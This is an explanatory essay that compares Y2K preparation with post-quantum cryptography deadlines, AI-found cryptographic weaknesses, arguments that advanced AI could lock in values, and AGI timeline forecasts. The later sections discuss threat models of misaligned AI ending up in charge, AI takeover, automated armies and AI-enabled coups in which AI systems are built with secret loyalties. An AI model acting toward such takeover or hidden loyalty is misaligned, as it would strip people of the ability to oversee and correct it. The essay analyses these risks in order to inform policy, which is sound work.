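Very little went wrong on the night of 31 December 1999. For a few days the US military couldn't properly process pictures from some spy satellites. A more serious failure went unnoticed for months. A hospital laboratory's computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages until May 2000, so more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

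Because there were few failures when the year 2000 began, many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. The programmers replied that little had gone wrong because they had fixed the software. Either explanation would account for the few failures, so anybody who wants to know whether the work was necessary has to look at places that did less of it.

Italy, Russia and South Korea spent little on preparing for the year 2000 bug and had about as few problems as the countries that spent heavily. In the United States, fewer than a third of schools had their most important systems ready in September 1999, and more than a million small businesses had done nothing. The unprepared schools and businesses mostly got through the first week of January 2000 without serious trouble. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin took this as evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary,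 and that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

The comparison is fair but limited. Countries that did little also tended to have fewer old, custom-built systems. They also benefited from other people's work, since a manufacturer that corrected its software for American banks sold the corrected version in Italy. Small firms mostly used standard programs that others had fixed. The evidence covers only those who did little while others did a great deal, so nobody knows what would have happened if everyone had done little.

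It is still good evidence about whether the last part of the spending was worthwhile. Suppose that checking a program costs $10,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of finding a serious fault. If a failure would cost a shop $20,000, its expected loss is $1,000, which is less than the cost of checking, so it should wait and see. A bank that would lose $5 million has an expected loss of $250,000 and should check. Probably the banks, telephone companies and tax offices were right to do the work, and governments went too far in urging everybody to check everything.

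The year 2000 bug was also an unusually easy case for a deadline argument, because the date was certain and organisations could test for the problem by setting the clock forward on a copy of their systems. They cannot run an equivalent test of their encryption against a future quantum computer.

### Data that somebody can record today

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers first agree on a secret key over a line that others may be listening to. They then use the key to encrypt everything else they send. The older methods of agreeing on a key depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful amount of time. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and uses much shorter keys.

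In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. Quantum computers are built from qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Today's machines have hundreds to a few thousand error-prone qubits (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, 2026), far too few to break today's encryption.

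A spy agency can start before it has a quantum computer able to break today's encryption. It records and stores the opening exchange and the scrambled traffic that follows. Once it has the machine, it works out the key from the exchange and reads the rest. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives this as a reason to act quickly. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, says adversaries are already collecting data. The loss is irreversible in the strict sense, because the owner of the data can't re-encrypt a copy that somebody else holds.

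The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently. The US standards agency, NIST, published the first three standards in August 2024.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, gave a simple test of whether an organisation has left this too late. Let x be the number of years that its data must stay secret, y the number of years it needs to change its encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. Some data will be exposed if

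x + y > z

Suppose the data must stay secret for 10 years, the migration takes 7, and the attack is 12 years away. The last message sent under the old encryption goes out in year 7 and must stay secret until year 17. The attacker can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for

10 + 7 − 12 = 5 years

Messages sent in the next two years will no longer need to be secret by year 12, so only those sent between years 2 and 7 are at risk. The organisation could protect them all by finishing the migration in two years instead of seven.

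The result changes a lot with z, the number that people know least about:

| Years until the attack | x + y − z | Traffic that is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −3 | None, even if the migration starts three years from now |
| 17 | 0 | None, if the migration starts today |
| 12 | 5 | Years 2 to 7 |
| 8 | 9 | The past two years and the next seven |
| 5 | 12 | The past five years and the next seven |

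If an attack is 17 years away, today is the latest date to start the migration. If it is 8 years away, even an instant migration couldn't protect any traffic from the past two years that somebody has recorded, but it would protect everything sent afterwards. The safeguard in the act-or-wait rule was worthless if it came late, whereas each year cut from the migration protects another year of traffic, so starting never becomes pointless.

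Mosca's inequality leaves out how much the secrets are worth. Nobody records most traffic, and few messages matter to a spy ten years later. An organisation that treats all its data as needing ten years of secrecy will hurry more than it should. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026) puts preparation, migration and the secrecy period one after another on a timeline, and describes the secrecy period as long for *some* high-value government and corporate data.

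Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, are different because a forger has to produce one while people still accept it. Recording old signatures doesn't help, so x is effectively zero, but y can be very long. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* points out that some devices check the signatures on their software with a method built into the hardware, which the owner may be unable to update after buying it. A machine bought this year and meant to run until 2045 may therefore need replacing early.

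### The official dates

Because nobody knows when quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption, governments have set their own deadlines for replacing it. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), NIST proposed to discourage the older public-key methods after 2030, starting with the weaker key sizes, and to forbid them in federal systems after 2035. The 2035 date comes from a memorandum President Biden signed in 2022, according to Skadden's *New executive orders and government strategy* (2026). President Trump's order of June 2026 set an earlier date for the most important civilian systems. The White House budget office's instructions to agencies for carrying out the order, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2026), keep the 2035 deadline for the rest.

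National security systems, such as those that carry classified information, have their own rules, which ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* and Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* summarise:

| Systems | Date | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| US national security | From 2027 | New purchases support quantum-resistant methods |
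| US national security | By 2030 | Agencies phase out older systems that can't run them |
| US national security | By 2035 | Every system is quantum-resistant |
| Other US federal, most important | End of 2030 | New methods for agreeing on keys |
| Other US federal, most important | End of 2031 | New methods for signatures |
| Other US federal, the rest | By 2035 | Full migration |

Replacing key exchange takes priority over replacing signatures because only key exchange protects data that somebody may be recording now. It is also easier to replace. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can switch their key exchange today at little cost, while signatures remain hard to replace. One difficulty is the size of the new signatures, which matters for satellite navigation or messages between cars. Regenscheid lists a signature at 384 bytes with one common version of RSA and 2,420 bytes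 with the smallest version of a new standard.

These dates don't predict when a quantum computer will arrive. OMB says only that one may come "in the coming decade". An agency that finishes in 2035 and has data that must stay secret for ten years is relying on no such machine existing before 2045.

### The shrinking machine

Researchers can't say when somebody will build a quantum computer that can break today's encryption, but they can estimate how big it must be. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, calculated that breaking a standard RSA key would take 20 million qubits. Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, cut this to under a million qubits running for less than a week. He assumed the same hardware, so the saving came from better mathematics, including approximate arithmetic that needs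 much less memory, and from more compact error correction.

Elliptic-curve cryptography turned out to be even easier to break. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in March that fewer than half a million qubits could break a 256-bit key in minutes. The team, mostly at Google, thought the details too dangerous to publish, so it released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the method exists without seeing it.

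Other estimates from 2026 are lower but assume hardware that nobody has built. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking RSA would take 22,593 qubits. Cat qubits resist one of the two main kinds of error, and most of the researchers work for a company that is developing them. Each qubit would have to avoid that error for about 100 years on average, far longer than anyone has measured. If that average were only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. An updated version of *Brace for impact* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13,000 atoms for a slower kind of machine.

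| Estimate | Target | Qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 (special type) | 3.14 days |

Suppose that the best machine has 1,000 qubits and that the number doubles every two years. Reaching 20 million would take about 29 years, and reaching 900,000, roughly Gidney's figure, would take about 20. On those assumptions, his paper made the estimated date of the attack nine years earlier without any new hardware. The 22,593-qubit design would bring it to nine years from now. The calculation is crude, because the quality of the qubits matters as much as the number, but it shows how unstable an estimated date can be, whereas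 the deadline of 1 January 2000 was fixed.

### December 2026

All these estimates concern quantum computers, but RSA and elliptic curves have never been proven secure against ordinary computers. People trusted them because decades of attempts to break them had failed. By 2026, AI systems were making new attempts.

The first results came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described AI-found attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the usual method for encrypting data once two computers share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

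Then several announcements came within a week, and people easily confused them. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers that included a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. On 2 December, the NSA urged all operators of US national security systems to speed up their migration immediately, because AI companies had reported discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the government had been referring to these findings.

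The public information about those weaknesses is limited:

- They affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet now. The fault is in the underlying mathematics, so correcting one company's software won't remove it.
- They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.
- They have nothing to do with the papers of 30 November.
- The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods.

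Neither company named the algorithms. They are probably among the public-key methods that the new standards replace, since moving to those standards is the remedy. Rumours that RSA was broken were already circulating, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations not to change their plans in response, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

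The papers of 30 November were less alarming than they sounded. They concerned the standards that everybody is supposed to be moving to, but the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky told ITPro that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the weakest approved versions.

The US government also seemed to contradict itself. The NSA described a "significant threat", but on the same day it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread" one. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, the security researcher Steve Povolny argues that the two statements are about different questions. As Mosca points out, data recorded today may be decrypted later even if its encryption holds now.

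Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He thought Britain's dates, 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for everything, were still soon enough, though organisations that could move faster should. The leader of the opposition, Kemi Badenoch, said of the 2031 date that "it is too long", LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports.

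An outsider cannot easily judge between them. After Babbush's team published its estimate, anybody could check it and put a new number into Mosca's inequality. The announcement of 5 December contains no such number, so organisations have to trust the agencies' view of how urgent this is. The two companies know the details, and their behaviour is some evidence that z might be small. They had planned to finish changing their own encryption several years from now, but they moved that to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

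They also showed that an organization can partly choose y, although their job is easier than most because both are young companies that write much of their own software. A hospital with fifteen-year-old scanners has to wait for its suppliers or buy new scanners.

### A defence against two threats

The governments that set the 2030 and 2035 deadlines were planning for quantum computers. The replacement encryption they prepared turned out to be useful against mathematical advances made by AI, which came sooner. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, suggested that "post-AI" might now be a better name for the new standards, LBC reports.

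The preparation mattered because the slowest part, NIST's process, was already over. It took about ten years, most of which went to letting cryptographers attack the candidates. If governments had waited to begin until a quantum computer looked close, the companies would have found the weaknesses in 2026 with no tested replacement available. Instead, the companies could speed up a migration that had already begun. People who doubted that quantum computers would arrive soon may still be right, but their doubt would have been a poor reason not to prepare.

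In Mosca's terms, z is the time until the *first* successful attack of any kind. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a quantum attack within ten years and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of a mathematical one. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28 per cent

A deadline argument based on one forecast can understate the case for a measure, because the same measure may also stop other threats, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Preparations for the year 2000 had a smaller benefit of this kind. Some New York firms credited the emergency plans they made for 2000 with helping them recover from the attacks of September 2001.

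It is partly luck that the replacement helps against both threats. Both attack the same old mathematics, and the new standards rely on something else. If AI had found a serious weakness in the new standards instead, the organisations that hurried would have been worse off than those that waited. That has nearly happened. In 2022, researchers using ordinary computers broke SIKE, a post-quantum method that NIST was considering, and HAWK had survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation before an AI helped to break it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote in July that if AI was going to become good at breaking codes, the middle of a migration was the best time for it, because people were still choosing what to migrate to.

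Organisations can protect themselves against a bad choice in two ways. They can use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both, although OMB warns that this is an intricate and expensive stopgap. Or they can build systems that let them easily swap one method for another. OMB recommends this as protection against "any future cryptographic vulnerability" as well as the quantum one. An organisation that had done this by December 2026 didn't need to know which algorithms the AI had weakened, as long as it had better ones to change to.

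## Whether advanced AI could make present choices permanent

An organisation that picks a weak encryption method can switch to a better one, and governments could still negotiate over nuclear weapons after 1949. Some researchers think advanced AI could end this ability to correct mistakes, because whoever controlled it could keep a society's laws or values unchanged for millions of years. If they are right, the arrival of such AI would be a deadline for many other decisions.

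Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case that advanced AI could lock in present choices in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, though it doesn't have to be superhuman. They argue that with AGI, an institution could preserve its goals exactly, keep pursuing them, and stop anybody from interfering.

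### How an institution could last for millions of years

Written laws preserve goals poorly. The Bible doesn't address technologies invented after it was written, and nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought of them. An AI could discuss a constitution with its founders, working through thousands of difficult cases, and then answer new questions as they would have.

Computers can also store such a mind almost without error. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of going wrong at a given point. If the institution keeps five copies and corrects them to the majority version every year, an error survives only when three copies fail at the same point, which has a probability of about

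10 × 0.01³ = 1 in 100,000

With 21 copies the probability is below one in ten quadrillion. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

The institution also needs officials who stay loyal. AI officials could have only the institution's goals, unlike human officials, who have ambitions of their own. They would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. To prevent this, the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original AI whenever an important question came up. It could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means. An institution that still feared drift could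 ban philosophy or halt technological and social change.

All this requires people to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AI's goals would only have to be close to what the founders wanted, and the AI could be slow and expensive, because an institution that ruled the world could ban competitors. If people can't solve even that version, the three expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which would also be hard to undo.

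Finnveden and his co-authors assume that a "dominant institution", one that already has uncontested military and economic power, would stop interference. It would have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or leaving for space without permission. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI to watch each person. They estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, or $88,000 per person per year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten years later it would cost between $300 and $15,000. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

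Natural disasters are a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of a natural catastrophe that ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, human civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million years without such a catastrophe. An AI civilisation should do better, because asteroids and volcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight, and computers can run on nuclear power.

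### What used to end regimes

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever, and none has succeeded. *AGI and Lock-in* examines why and argues that each reason could stop applying.

When rulers die, their successors bring different ideas, which the economist Bryan Caplan considers the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI doesn't age, and better medicine might keep human rulers alive longer too. But ending ageing alone would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, so dictators usually lose power for some other reason first.

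Values change as new generations and new technologies arrive. Farming favoured hierarchies, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. A regime that had already made every major invention would face no more such shocks, and a dominant one might be too far ahead for any invention to threaten it. MacAskill adds that rulers could choose the preferences of the AIs they create, and perhaps eventually of human children, so that the population would sincerely approve of the regime.

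Revolts and coups often succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. An automated army that reliably obeyed the regime would do neither. This seems the most worrying of the changes because it requires only robots and AI systems that can replace the people who might refuse an order, not immortality or perfect memory.

Foreign powers have also ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost World War II. Japan had almost suppressed guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AGI would not remove the threat from foreign powers unless it led to something like a world government.

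### How confident they are

Finnveden and his co-authors claim that such an institution is feasible, but not that anybody will build one. They accept that almost nobody might want an institution that its own founders could never change. They also don't claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists.

In "AGI and Lock-in", Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and dominance solid but are less certain that an AI's goals could be kept fixed. They know of no credible objection to complete stability but can't exclude every source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve this by stagnating. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible if no aliens turn up, but claim only that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20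 per cent.

One general reason to expect lock-in is that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can never leave will eventually enter one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 63 per cent within 1,000 years and over 99 per cent within 5,000. But it is only 1 per cent within the next ten years, so this reasoning alone doesn't establish a deadline. Anyone arguing for one has to explain why the yearly chance is about to rise.

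MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make present choices permanent. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly in ways other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement, and he gives no derivation for it.

### Decay and competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that an immortal mind would have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, and their values change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots" as the systems around it change.

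Restarting an original copy would solve part of this problem, because the copy wouldn't have changed. But a mind from 2040 might poorly understand the world of 3040. The institution could avoid that by stopping the world from changing, but only if it already controlled the world. So the claim about stable goals depends partly on the claim about dominance.

Hanson also doubts that anyone will gain such control. He expects competition to continue, and he had already made this criticism of Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued that this might be the most important century in history, partly because lock-in could begin in it. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Karnofsky, 2021), he conceded that his discussion of lock-in was thin. He thought technology could remove most causes of change, including ageing, disorder and natural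 disasters, but that competition between societies might survive.

Karnofsky gave three reasons why competition might not continue. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. The major powers could divide up space and agree to leave each other alone. Settlements in space might also be much easier to defend than to attack. He also pointed out that unending competition would fairly predictably leave the most ambitious and aggressive beings with most of the resources. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen. A decision that led to such a future could be as permanent as one made by a dictator.

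Karnofsky's last reply was that most of his case holds without lock-in, because people would still have only one chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something else. That is reasonable, but in making this reply he gives up the claim that the results would last for billions of years.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that no institution in history has been dominant in the sense the lock-in argument requires, not even the United States when it alone had the atomic bomb. They see no obvious path from AGI to such an institution if AGI appears in liberal democracies, where elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to prevent one. They conclude that lock-in depends mainly on institutions and only secondarily on technology.

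History may be a poor guide here if growth speeds up. A country six months ahead of its rival has an economy less than 2 per cent larger when both double every 20 years. If both double every six months, its economy is twice as large. Democratic institutions might also fail from within. *How to Make the Future Better* (MacAskill, 2025) describes work on AI-enabled coups, in which a leader gets AI systems loyal to one person, or a small group builds secret loyalties into them.

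Goldstein and Salib are right that the uncertainty is in how anybody would come to rule the world. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a good case that somebody who already had that power could keep it, but says much less about how they would get it. For people deciding what to do now, the important date is therefore when one group could gain that much power, which may be long before the technology exists to preserve a constitution for a million years.

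### When influence runs out

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the deadline for preventing a takeover is the day the people trying to prevent it lose the ability to do much about it. That day might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI. For example, AI might still be weak but so profitable that no government could restrain it. Or AI propaganda might have made politics so partisan that nobody would listen to a warning.

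Work on a safeguard may have to start years earlier if the political support it needs will not last. Suppose that a takeover would happen in 2040 and that a safeguard takes three years to build. Work would have to start by 2037. If the safeguard also needs political support that will be gone by 2034, work would have to start by 2031.

Readers objected that there is no such date to discover. A point of no return depends on who is trying to change course and what means they have, as with the tanker approaching the rocks. People might also lose influence gradually, which Kokotajlo had allowed for, and they might gain some as they learn more. His argument is therefore a good reason to look for the earliest thing a plan depends on, but it is a poor basis for naming the year when it will be too late.

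MacAskill suggests another way lock-in could come early. A world government might at first be secure for only ten years. If it used those ten years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40, it would have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a government can stay in power permanently depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in every period, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will certainly fall eventually. If it halves the risk each period, to 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, it has an 81 per cent chance of never falling. A government that looks temporary could therefore become permanent, but only if it keeps reducing its risk of losing power.

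### Which decisions can wait

The usual reason for keeping the future open is that people today are probably wrong about important things. MacAskill told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in February 2026 that locking in today's best guesses could lock in errors that nobody can see yet. He and Ord have both proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes as long as it needs to decide what to do with the future. Goldstein and Salib are less worried about fixed values, because markets can make selfish people useful to one another. They admit this is reassuring only to those who measure welfare by whether people get what they want.

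If later people will be wiser, and will have better AI to advise them, they should take as many of the decisions as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which ones can be left to them:

| Decision | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Yes | AI may soon do it far faster |
| Controlling nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should study it now |
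| Stopping people from seizing power with AI | No | They could succeed before AI is good enough to help prevent it |
| Norms for autonomous weapons | No | Governments are setting precedents now |
| Training officials and building institutions | No | Both take years, however good the AI |
| Promises to share power | No | Whoever wins will have no reason to make them |

Some decisions can wait only if people act now to delay them. For example, nobody knows how to divide up other star systems fairly, but governments could agree not to send out settlers until they have worked that out. Chances to make such rules may be rare, since the last major space treaty has gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

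The argument about sharing power relies on not knowing who will win. Suppose that a country has a 20 per cent chance of winning a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and would then control everything. It could instead accept a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources. If it values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less, the guarantee is worth √20, or about 4.5, and the gamble is worth

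0.2 × √100 = 2

The country should take the deal. Once it has won, however, it would rather keep everything, which is worth 10 to it, than honor the deal, which is worth 4.5. The deal can therefore be made only before there is a winner, and it works only if something can hold the winner to it. It also appeals less to a leader who values every extra unit equally, because the guarantee and the gamble are then both worth 20.

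MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison suits cheap measures such as training officials. It fits less well with their call to act early so that responsible actors control superintelligence, because somebody has to decide who counts as responsible.

### Early rules as the lock-in

Hanson thinks trying to prevent lock-in could cause it. An authority strong enough to hold back competition for centuries while humanity reflects would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He suspects that many supporters of such plans think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in a fair competition. He gives MacAskill credit for being less certain, but says MacAskill's book doesn't consider this danger.

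In the book, MacAskill does recognise a related problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox. People may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Goldstein and Salib's criticism is similar to Hanson's. They call the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because it sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice.

Early rules have often preserved the power of those who wrote them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did this for the five nuclear powers of its day. The US Constitution gives every state two senators regardless of population, and no amendment can take this equality away from a state without its consent. These rules helped secure agreement at the time, and those who gained from them can still block changes. If an AI enforced a treaty, later generations might not even be able to break it.

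A rule could instead fix only the procedure for changing other rules. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests institutions that resist every kind of change except a few approved ones, such as voting or moral reflection. This is better than fixing the outcomes of those processes, but someone must still decide who votes. Goldstein and Salib note that AI voters would be easy to copy, so giving each copy a vote could give control to whoever made the most copies. But permanently excluding AIs from voting could be a serious injustice if some turn out to have interests that matter.

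Believing that a deadline is near increases the risk that someone will lock in their values. MacAskill observes that people who expect somebody's values to become permanent may think it reckless not to lock in their own. Advocates of attacking the Soviet Union in the 1940s reasoned in much the same way.

The objection is strongest against measures that create one powerful enforcer, such as a single international project to build AGI. MacAskill acknowledges that such a project would increase the risk of autocracy and wants power inside it divided. The objection is much weaker against rules that spread power, such as requiring an army to buy its AI from several suppliers.

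### Commitments that expire

Rules that lapse unless renewed let people act early without deciding permanently. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill proposes something similar for questions people can't yet answer well, including what rights AIs should have. He suggests a law could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years, since AI may cause a lot to happen in a short time.

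His main example is the satellite organisation Intelsat. Governments founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in Intelsat because the first terms were temporary. But the interim agreements lasted nine years, which would be a very long time during a rapid advance in AI.

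*Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, also by MacAskill, applies the idea to a pause in AI development. Viatopia is his word for a society that is on course for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. The leading country would stop frontier development for one month, which is easier to agree to than a decade. Its leaders could then extend the pause by another month, and later by longer periods, using what they had learned and better advice from AI. He also imagines a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The convention could adopt temporary rules for a year and then meet again.

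A country can pause alone only while it has a lead. If it is six months ahead and its rivals keep working at full speed, six one-month pauses use up the lead. Any further pause would require an agreement with its rivals, and each side would be tempted to cheat, especially because software improvements are hard to monitor. MacAskill thinks cooperation is still possible, since no government wants an economy that doubles every six months and spies would probably notice a country that broke the agreement.

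Delaying a decision by a month is worthwhile only if leaders can learn something in that time. They might get a useful answer from a safety test in a month, but they are unlikely to settle what rights AIs should have.

The rule for what happens when a pause expires also matters. A single country can end a pause that lapses without unanimous renewal, or prolong one that continues until everyone agrees to stop. Under the second rule, opponents will suspect from the start that a one-month pause will be extended repeatedly. They would have some reason to, because extending a pause month by month works the same way as extending a dictator's power decade by decade.

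Expiry dates are also wrong for promises to share power. Rivals can make such a promise because nobody knows who will win, but a renewable one would come up for renewal after everybody knew. If the United States and China agreed for five years to share the benefits of superintelligence, and one of them built it in the fourth, the winner could wait for the agreement to lapse. They would need a lasting promise, and would have to write it before they knew much about the world it would govern.

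## How disagreement about AI dates changes the decision

The deadline for rivals to agree on sharing power, or to settle anything else that AI might make permanent, depends on when the AI arrives. Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Part of that range is real disagreement, and part exists because forecasters use similar names for different things.

### What the forecasters mean

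In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a demanding definition of AGI. A company must sell a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when over half the panel agrees that it has.

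The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't, those figures fall to roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, with 40 per cent by 2050, so the odds become even only in the late 2050s.

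The panel also forecast when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. The same panel therefore gave dates about 20 years apart for two milestones that both sound like AI doing a professional's job. The experts also gave AI a 35 per cent chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Some of them evidently expect enormous changes before anything meets the survey's definition of AGI.

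OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the full researcher could also set its own research questions. Elsewhere OpenAI expects only that AI may do "a significant fraction" of its research by March 2028, alongside its human staff. The company could therefore meet this weaker goal on time and still miss the stricter one.

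In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord chooses his threshold for transformative AI by what would disrupt people's plans. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038. He contrasts two other forecasts. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

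Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made Anthropic's prediction precise enough to test and gave it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. By May 2026 Anthropic was writing that such AI "may be close at hand" and describing two scenarios for 2028. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, however, Jeffrey Ding questions the assumption that such AI is two years away.

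The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

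| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers better than the best human team | 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (goal) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that does eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that does eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 |
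| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than most professionals in every desk job | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than most professionals in every desk job | 2050, if before 2100 |

Much of the gap between OpenAI's date of 2028 and the experts' date of 2050 comes from different definitions. A system could automate AI research while lawyers and accountants still outperformed it at their own jobs.

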